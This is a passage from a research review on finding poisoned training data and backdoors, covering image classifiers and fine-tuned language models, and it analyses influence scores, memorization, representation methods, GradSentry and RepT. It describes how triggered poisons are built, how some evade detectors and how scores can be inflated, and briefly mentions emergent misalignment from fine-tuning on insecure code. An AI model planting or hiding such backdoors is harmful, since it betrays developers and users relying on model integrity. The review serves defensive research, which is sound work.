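The third reason is that whether a sample looks typical depends on what the defender measures. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that some backdoors can largely evade detectors that look for poisons in a network's internal representations, although the evasion weakens when there are many poisons. All four defences they tested use representations, so their results don't show whether influence scores would have exposed the poisons.

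*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* provides some indirect evidence, since it tests one of these attacks. Its detector, which uses gradients but not influence scores, caught 89% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the clean samples, while activation clustering caught no poisons. But another representation-based detector caught 99% of the poisons in the same test, so they had not blended in very well. This is not surprising at such a high dose, as the reported detection figures imply that about 10% of the training samples were poisons.

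Liu and colleagues designed their influence-space detector because strong attacks can break the separation between poisons and clean samples in representation space. They report a low attack success rate after detection, but this is an average over eight attacks and could hide a failure on the attack whose poisons are hardest to tell from clean samples. The detector also uses influence vectors, so it could work even if the poisons' self-influence scores were typical.

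A poisoned sample whose representation resembles those of other samples does not necessarily have a low memorization score, because a network can give similar representations even to samples it memorized separately. The resemblance is therefore compatible with both accounts of how the network learned the backdoor.

Adding poisons lowers each one's memorization score, but Qi and colleagues found that it makes the poisons easier to detect in the representations. The number of poisons may therefore affect the two measurements in opposite ways, although nobody appears to have measured both on the same attack. If it does, an attacker who wants to avoid both kinds of detector would need enough poisons to lower the memorization scores but too few to be detected in the representations, and such a number may not exist.

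In Hammoudeh and Lowd's evasion test, the attacker tried to hide the poisons' influence on an affected test input. The method's success there does not extend to self-influence, which such an attacker might find easier to lower.

### High scores that an outsider can produce

Neither a low score nor a high one establishes whether a sample is poisoned. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* shows that a data supplier can greatly raise the memorization scores of chosen images without changing their labels or accessing the training process. The supplier's motive in that paper is to earn more from a marketplace that pays more for highly memorized data.

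The table shows the average score of the chosen images for a VGG-11 network, before and after the supplier altered them, for different numbers of altered images.

| Dataset | Before | After, 10 images | After, 100 images | After, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

With 10 altered images, the average score exceeded Feldman's example threshold of 0.5 on all three datasets. The scores fell as the number of altered images grew, much as poisons' scores should when more of them share a trigger. The altered images may have had enough in common for the network to predict some of their labels from the others. The network may also have fitted fewer of them, which would lower the scores too. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed, so testing the model on them would not have revealed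 the manipulation.

Substitutes for the score that take less compute were also vulnerable. One measures how slowly a network becomes confident in a sample's label during training. With ResNet-18, altering 100 images moved them from around the 50th percentile of this measure to above the 99th on all three datasets.

The substitute measures can also differ from the memorization score. Replacing ten CIFAR-10 images with pictures from an unrelated dataset raised the slow-learning measure by 0.61 on VGG-11, but the memorization score by only 0.02. A likely reason is that the networks trained for just ten passes through the data and never fitted most of these pictures, which would keep their memorization scores near zero.

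These results make a high score weaker evidence that a sample is poisoned. None of the altered images belonged to a backdoor, yet they scored highly, as rare and mislabelled images do in ordinary datasets. An attacker could also inflate the scores of harmless samples so that a defender discards them, while the poisons of a saturated backdoor keep scores near zero. The experiments did not test whether scores can be lowered, so they do not show that an attacker can make a lone, effective poison score as typical.

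### When the scores are fragile

*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* also offers a theory of when such manipulation is possible. It uses *max-KL stability*, which is equivalent to differential privacy. A training algorithm $A$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-stable if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one sample and any set $R$ of possible outcomes,

$$P\big(A(S)\in R\big)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(A(S')\in R\big)+\delta.$$

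Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that no single sample can change the outcome much. Taking $R$ to be the models that give a sample its assigned label leads directly to a limit on the memorization score:

$$\mathrm{mem}_i\le 1-e^{-\epsilon}(1-\delta).$$

For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no sample can score above about 0.10, whatever a supplier does to it. For $\epsilon=3$, the limit is 0.95, which offers almost no protection.

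The paper's main theorem is that a stable algorithm, whose memorization scores never exceed $\delta$, can still be badly wrong about the population its data came from. For a count whose largest possible value is $M$, the error is at least $\gamma M$ with probability at least $\delta/(2\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is any number larger than $\delta$ and the dataset contains at least $1/\gamma$ samples. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$, for example, the error is at least a tenth of the maximum at least 5% of the time.

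The paper concludes that a sufficiently accurate algorithm without a formal guarantee of stability is open to manipulation. The proof does not fully establish this, because it constructs only one stable algorithm and one count on which that algorithm does badly. It does not rule out other algorithms that are both stable and accurate. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of fragility than the theorem.

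Stability also shows that low individual scores guarantee little about the combined effect of a group. For $\delta=0$, removing $k$ samples can change the probability of an outcome by at most $1-e^{-k\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, this limit is 0.10 for one sample but 0.993 for 50. A stability guarantee can therefore ensure that every poisoned sample scores as typical, yet it does not rule out 50 of them planting a backdoor together.

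### From a typical score to a learned rule

A poisoned sample's typical score doesn't show that the model learned a rule if the sample contributed nothing to the backdoor. The clearest example is the 75 plain clean-label images that Turner and colleagues found ineffective. They should score close to zero, but so would the same images without a trigger. A low score is evidence of a learned rule only if the poisons have a large effect as a group, so a researcher also has to remove all of them and retrain the model to measure that effect.

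Removing only some of the poisons can give the wrong answer about whether the model learned the trigger from them. An attack can survive the loss of many rarely forgotten poisons, as *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also found. The removed poisons may have been useless, or the model may have learned the trigger from them but been able to learn it from the remaining poisons too.

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher can also train a network on only the clean data and the samples in question. Suppose that a training set contains 100 trucks and 100 ordinary birds, all with a red square and the label "bird", and that 50 trucks are enough for a success rate of 97%. Removing either the 100 birds or 50 of the trucks changes nothing. But when each group is added separately to the clean data, the 50 trucks produce a strong backdoor and the 100 birds a weak one. Removing all 200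 samples would have ended the attack and wrongly made the birds seem partly responsible for it.

Deleting clean-label poisons also deletes correctly labelled pictures. If those pictures are rare, the network may become worse at recognizing the target class, which could change the attack's success rate for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Keeping the pictures and erasing only the trigger avoids this.

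A low influence-function estimate may also be wrong, as the tests by Li and colleagues show, so researchers should confirm it by retraining many times without the sample.

A low score combined with a large group effect does not prove that the network learned a rule about a trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd studied a clean-label attack on a single test picture in which gradient length was a poor guide to which samples were poisons, yet the poisons together changed the prediction for that picture without any trigger. To show that the network learned a rule about a trigger, a researcher must also add the trigger to many kinds of new pictures and find that the network gives them the attacker's label.

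## Finding poisoned fine-tuning data in language models

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model when a developer *fine-tunes* it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of prompts and responses. Each poisoned sample pairs a prompt containing a trigger with the response the attacker wants, such as detailed help with a crime. Researchers have had mixed results looking for these samples with the same gradient estimates they use on images.

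### Influence scores for text

For a training sample $z$ with prompt $x$ and response tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the loss is an average over the response:

$$L(z,\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The influence formulas use the gradient of this average in place of an image's gradient. Many studies fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a few small matrices added to it, so they need gradients only for those matrices.

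Averaging gradients over tokens tends to give short responses higher self-influence scores. If the token gradients all had length $r$ and were perpendicular to one another, the average over $n$ tokens would have length $r/\sqrt n$, and TracIn self-influence would be proportional to $r^2/n$. A five-token response would then score 20 times as high as a 100-token one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real gradients in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. Gradient length fell as responses got longer, with some very large values among the shortest responses.

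In clean text, high self-influence flags passages that are garbled or out of place. In *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023) used mT5, a multilingual model, to score 10,000 web passages in each of English, Hindi and Bengali, before and after shuffling the words. Average self-influence was much higher for the shuffled text in all three languages. It was also higher for English text from an unfamiliar domain than for randomly chosen English text.

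When Thakkar and colleagues trained a new model without the highest-scoring passages, its result on a multilingual question-answering test rose from 49.1 to 51.6 out of 100. Removing the lowest-scoring passages instead gave a result of 47.9.

The experiment did not include backdoors. A fluent poison whose trigger appears in hundreds of other samples lacks both properties that raised the scores.

### Starting from a harmful response

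Most tests on poisoned fine-tuning data start with a triggered prompt and the bad response it produces, then rank the training samples by their influence on that response. This measures cross-influence, so it does not show whether the poisons' self-influence is high or low.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on harmful requests. The training response complied if the request ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode" and refused otherwise. They made three datasets, with one, three and five triggers and 300 training samples per trigger.

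They tested three gradient methods: the plain dot product of two gradients, and two approximations of influence functions. They also tested a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts at the last token. For each triggered test prompt, they measured what percentage of the 300 highest-ranked training samples had the same trigger. The table shows these percentages. The chance level assumes that samples without a trigger form one more group of 300.

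| Triggers | Chance | Llama 2, gradient methods | Llama 2, representations | Mistral, gradient methods | Mistral, representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 73–76 | 99.9 | 73–79 | 98.3 |
| 3 | 25 | 21–35 | 99.1 | 28 | 94.6 |
| 5 | 17 | 25–27 | 91.3 | 18–19 | 88.9 |

The gradient methods scored lower partly because the chance level fell, but with several triggers they were often little better than chance. The measure also counts a poison with the wrong trigger as a miss. A method that found only poisons but could not tell their triggers apart would score 33% with three triggers and 20% with five, close to the observed results.

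Such confusion could arise if the model had learned one general behavior of complying and linked several triggers to it, because the poisons' gradients would then be largely similar. Errors in the estimates are at least as likely an explanation. Lin and colleagues used retraining on images and separated the poisons of three simultaneous attacks almost perfectly.

The gradient methods also performed poorly when harmful samples had no trigger and were rare. With 20 harmful samples in a set of about 250, they ranked a harmful sample first in at most 7.3% of tests on Llama 2, compared with 97.7% for rankings based on representations.

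The 2025 paper, by the same four researchers, tested a backdoor in general instruction data. They poisoned 5% of 5,000 samples by putting "TY" at the start of the prompt and changing the sentiment of the response. The backdoor worked on over 99% of triggered prompts in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The gradient methods had an AUPRC of 4% to 11%, where chance is 5%. The researchers' new method, RepT, reached 100% on all three.

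RepT describes each sample by two vectors from one layer of the network and compares samples by the angle between their descriptions:

$$h(z)=\big[H(z)_{\text{last}}\,;\ \nabla_H L(z)_{\text{first}}\big],\qquad \mathrm{score}(z,z')=\cos\big(h(z),h(z')\big).$$

$H(z)_{\text{last}}$ is the representation at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the whole prompt. $\nabla_H L(z)_{\text{first}}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. It gives the direction in which that representation would have to change to make the response more likely. In tests on harmful data, using both vectors worked better than using either alone.

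### Why representations worked better

A poisoned response in the 2025 test still answers an ordinary instruction, so most of its gradient probably reflects ordinary content. The trigger contributes a small part, spread over many parameters. But if the trigger is going to change the response, the model must have detected it by the end of the prompt, so a representation taken there contains the relevant information in one place. Using a single position also avoids the bias towards short responses.

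Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. Li and colleagues added 100 samples to 900 clean ones to teach the models that the symbol for silver is Na. TracIn found the false samples with an AUPRC of 55% on Llama 2, compared with 6% for the backdoor samples. The false samples shared a topic and a wrong answer, which should make their gradients much easier to tell from those of clean samples.

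The inverse Hessian might have helped by giving less weight to directions that many samples share, but in the 2024 experiments it changed little. Li and colleagues attribute this to the damping term $\lambda$. For a Hessian of low rank, they argue,

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac1\lambda I,$$

so an influence function becomes a rescaled dot product of gradients. Low rank is not enough for this, though. The approximation also needs the curvature to be small compared with $\lambda$, and it fails in the few strongly curved directions, which may be where many of the gradients lie. The near-identical results of the plain dot product and one of the influence functions are better evidence that the correction had little effect in practice.

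They also argue that changes in parameters predict changes in behaviour poorly. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning it on harmful data, but it complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after the harmless data and 91% after the harmful data. This objection is weaker, because influence estimates depend on the direction of a change as well as its size.

Similarity between representations shows that the model processes two texts alike, but it doesn't show that training on one changes the output on the other. In both backdoor tests, every training sample with the trigger was poisoned, so a method that only recognized the trigger would have scored perfectly.

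### Harmless samples with the same trigger

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a poisoning attack in which the trigger phrase worked only alongside a second phrase. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 poisoned samples, the prompt contained both a trigger phrase beginning "calibration protocol" and a phrase beginning "Review Set", and the response ended in a wrong answer. Another 500 samples paired the trigger with "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. The other 4,000 had no trigger. The attack succeeded on 80.9% of new questions that contained both the trigger and the "Review Set" phrase, while accuracy stayed at about 94% when either was missing.

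The paper's main argument is that influence methods often disagree because they answer different questions. It defines the influence of training sample $k$ on a test input $q$ as

$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\theta)\big].$$

$B$ is the measured behaviour, such as the loss on a response. The trained model's parameters are $\theta$, and the parameters after a change to sample $k$ are $\theta_k$. A researcher has to choose $B$, the change (such as removing the sample or giving it more weight), and the training that follows.

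These choices can change the ranking even without approximation. For a linear classifier of clothing images, Li and colleagues calculated exact influences on the loss and on the *logit*, the classifier's raw score for a class. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.41. Influence after a single gradient step had a correlation of only 0.04 with influence after full re-optimization, which they estimated with the inverse Hessian.

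In the backdoor test, the logit of the attacker's answer was the best choice. The table gives the AUPRC, in per cent, for finding the 500 poisoned samples. Chance is about 10%. TRAK and LESS are gradient methods designed for large models.

| Method | Loss on the whole response | Logit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 48.1 | 87.2 |
| Dot product of final gradients | 9.2 | 22.1 |
| TRAK | 8.9 | 19.3 |
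| LESS | 9.1 | 18.3 |

Each response gives an explanation and then the answer, and the attacker changed only the answer. A loss averaged over the whole response therefore mostly measures how well the model predicts the explanation. If the model already assigns the answer a high probability, the low-loss effect shrinks that token's contribution further. Using the logit instead of the loss avoids both problems. TracIn's use of earlier checkpoints probably explains much of its advantage over the dot product of final gradients.

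Similarity between representations averaged 49.2%, but it varied greatly between training runs. It also flagged 21% of the harmless samples with the trigger, twice as many as a random selection would, while TracIn with the answer logit flagged 0.1% of them. Representation methods may therefore have succeeded in the earlier tests partly because those tests had no harmless samples with the trigger.

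When Li and colleagues removed the 500 samples that TracIn ranked highest and retrained the model, attack success fell to 5.3%, almost the same as after removing exactly the 500 poisons (5.0%), even though about 16% of the poisons, roughly 80 samples, remained in the training set. In the image experiments by Goel and colleagues, 100 remaining poisons were enough to keep a backdoor working. The attack in Li and colleagues' experiment may need more poisons because the model also learns from the 500 harmless samples with the trigger not to respond to the trigger alone.

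The poisons' influence was largely specific to prompts that met the attacker's conditions, as expected if the model had learned a rule that combines two phrases. When Li and colleagues traced other combinations of prompt and answer in the backdoored model, the AUPRC for the poisons never exceeded 31%. This suggests that TracIn didn't find the poisons just because they contained wrong answers, although the answer logit was also good at finding samples with wrong answers in a separate test without any trigger.

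Using the logit also raised TracIn's AUPRC on two other models, from 24.6% to 85.5% on Gemma 2 and from 11.5% to 46.4% on Llama 3.1, where the attack succeeded only 49% of the time.

Starting from a bad output can reveal a link to training data even when there is no trigger. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The study compared the gradients of those harmful answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code samples. The insecure samples' gradients were more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUROC of 60% for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model. The study did not test trigger backdoors, but it shows that very different texts can push a model in related directions, so similar gradients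 do not prove a shared trigger.

### Scores that need no bad output

A defender who has not yet seen the backdoor work needs a score that uses only the training samples. The simplest is the length of each sample's gradient, which gives the same ranking as TracIn self-influence at a single checkpoint. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, gradient length had an AUPRC of 11.5%, hardly better than the 10.5% of a random ranking. Its top 5% of samples contained slightly fewer poisons than the random ranking's. The rough formula $1-g(p-1)$ gives the poisons an average memorization score of about 0.19 at an attack success rate of 80.9%, so exact memorization scores might not have found them reliably either.

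Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use the shape of the gradient instead of its size. For each sample they compute the gradient of the model's last layer, which turns representations into token predictions. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ measure how much of it lies along each of its main directions. The score is their normalized entropy:

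$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sigma_l}.$$

With $k=16$, the score ranges from 0, when one direction dominates, to 1, when all 16 are equally strong. GradSentry sets a threshold at the dip between the two peaks in the distribution of scores and removes samples that score above it.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama 2 with four question-answering datasets and four attacks, usually with 10% of the samples poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and reduced attack success to 0%.

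It also removed many clean samples. On the WebQA dataset, it found every poison, but its F1 score, which combines the share of poisons found with precision, was 70% to 73%. This implies a precision of about 53% to 58%, so it discarded roughly 8% to 10% of the clean samples. Another method, which clusters gradients, missed about 11% of the WebQA poisons, but attack success after its filtering was also 0%, apparently because the remaining poisons were too few to establish the backdoor.

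Zhao and colleagues argue that poisons have high entropy because they must both preserve the model's normal behaviour and teach it the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more directions. Response length could also explain the high entropy. In the last layer, each response token contributes a rank-one matrix, so the gradient for a response of $n$ tokens has at most $n$ nonzero singular values and an entropy of at most $\log n/\log 16$. A six-token response can therefore have an entropy of at most 0.65, below GradSentry's fallback threshold of 0.7. All the attacks added the same long ending, with a malicious link, to the answer. If clean answers are often just a name or a date, the score may partly separate long responses from short ones.

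GradSentry also computes its scores before fine-tuning, when the model has not yet learned the backdoor, so its success provides little evidence about how the trained model stores the backdoor.

### Memorizing a repeated element

*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* describes a text backdoor as memorization of a repeated element: a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style. A model $M$ has *$\beta$-memorization* of a trigger element $e$ with target label $t$ if

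$$P\big(M(x\oplus e)=t\big)\ge\beta$$

for every text $x$ that lacks the element and does not already get the label $t$. Here $x\oplus e$ is the text with the element added. This is a stricter form of the attack success rate, since it requires success on every text and not just on average.

In a saturated dirty-label attack with $\beta=0.95$, each poisoned text would have a memorization score of at most about 0.05, so a model that strongly memorizes the element would only weakly memorize each text that contains it.

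*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* supports its claim with a theorem about repetition. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\log d+\log(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $R$ is the error on new texts with the trigger, $\hat R$ is the error on the poisons, $N$ is the number of poisons, and $d$ is the number of different models that training could produce. For $d=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term falls from 0.45 with 25 poisons to 0.09 with 625.

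For a real network, the bound is far too loose to explain anything. The base version of the language model BERT has about 110 million parameters, and if each is a 32-bit number, the second term drops below 1 only with more than a billion poisons. The theorem also assumes that the poisons are a random sample of all possible texts with the trigger. Even where the theorem applies, a falling upper bound does not prove that the error falls.

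The experiments, which are better evidence, used BERT and 6,920 sentences from film reviews. One attack used a nonsense word such as "tq" as the trigger, and another used a whole sentence. With 1 to 25 poisons, attack success stayed below 50%. For the nonsense word, success reached 89% with 0.85% of the data poisoned (about 59 sentences), 95% with 1% and 100% with 5%. Under the rule account, the curve $g$ should rise steeply and level off in this way. The dirty-label poisons' memorization scores would then fall from above 0.5 to about 0.1 between 25 and 59 poisons, although nobody has measured them.

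The paper's defence lists every element that appears in more than 0.5% of the training samples, adds each one to texts that lack it, and checks whether the trained model switches to one particular label at least 85% of the time. If so, the defender removes all samples containing that element and retrains. In the film reviews, this check reduced 15,104 distinct words to 368 candidates. Across three datasets and four attacks, average attack success fell from 93.4% to 11.2%, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.9%. Removing all the poisoned samples and nothing else would have lowered attack success to 10.0%.

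The method also worked on Alpaca, a text-generating model. The attack made Alpaca write negatively about Joe Biden, and the method cut the attack's success rate from 44.5% to 0%.

On a dataset of offensive messages, the defence also flagged three common insults that no attacker had planted. The model had learned from ordinary data that these words almost always go with the label "offensive". This is a text example of the point in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger can look like a natural feature.

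Element-wise memorization shares features with both accounts. Nothing in English connects "tq" with praise, so the model has to memorize the link itself, like an irregular verb. But the individual poisons are interchangeable examples of that link, so element-wise memorization fits the rule account better. The finding that small language models learn backdoored sequences faster than random noise also fits the rule account.

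*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* reports that text attacks with a different trigger for each input, and so no repeated element, have low success rates unless the attacker also controls the training process. This suggests that memorizing poisoned samples separately is not enough to create a working backdoor, because if it were, these attacks should succeed through poisoned data alone.
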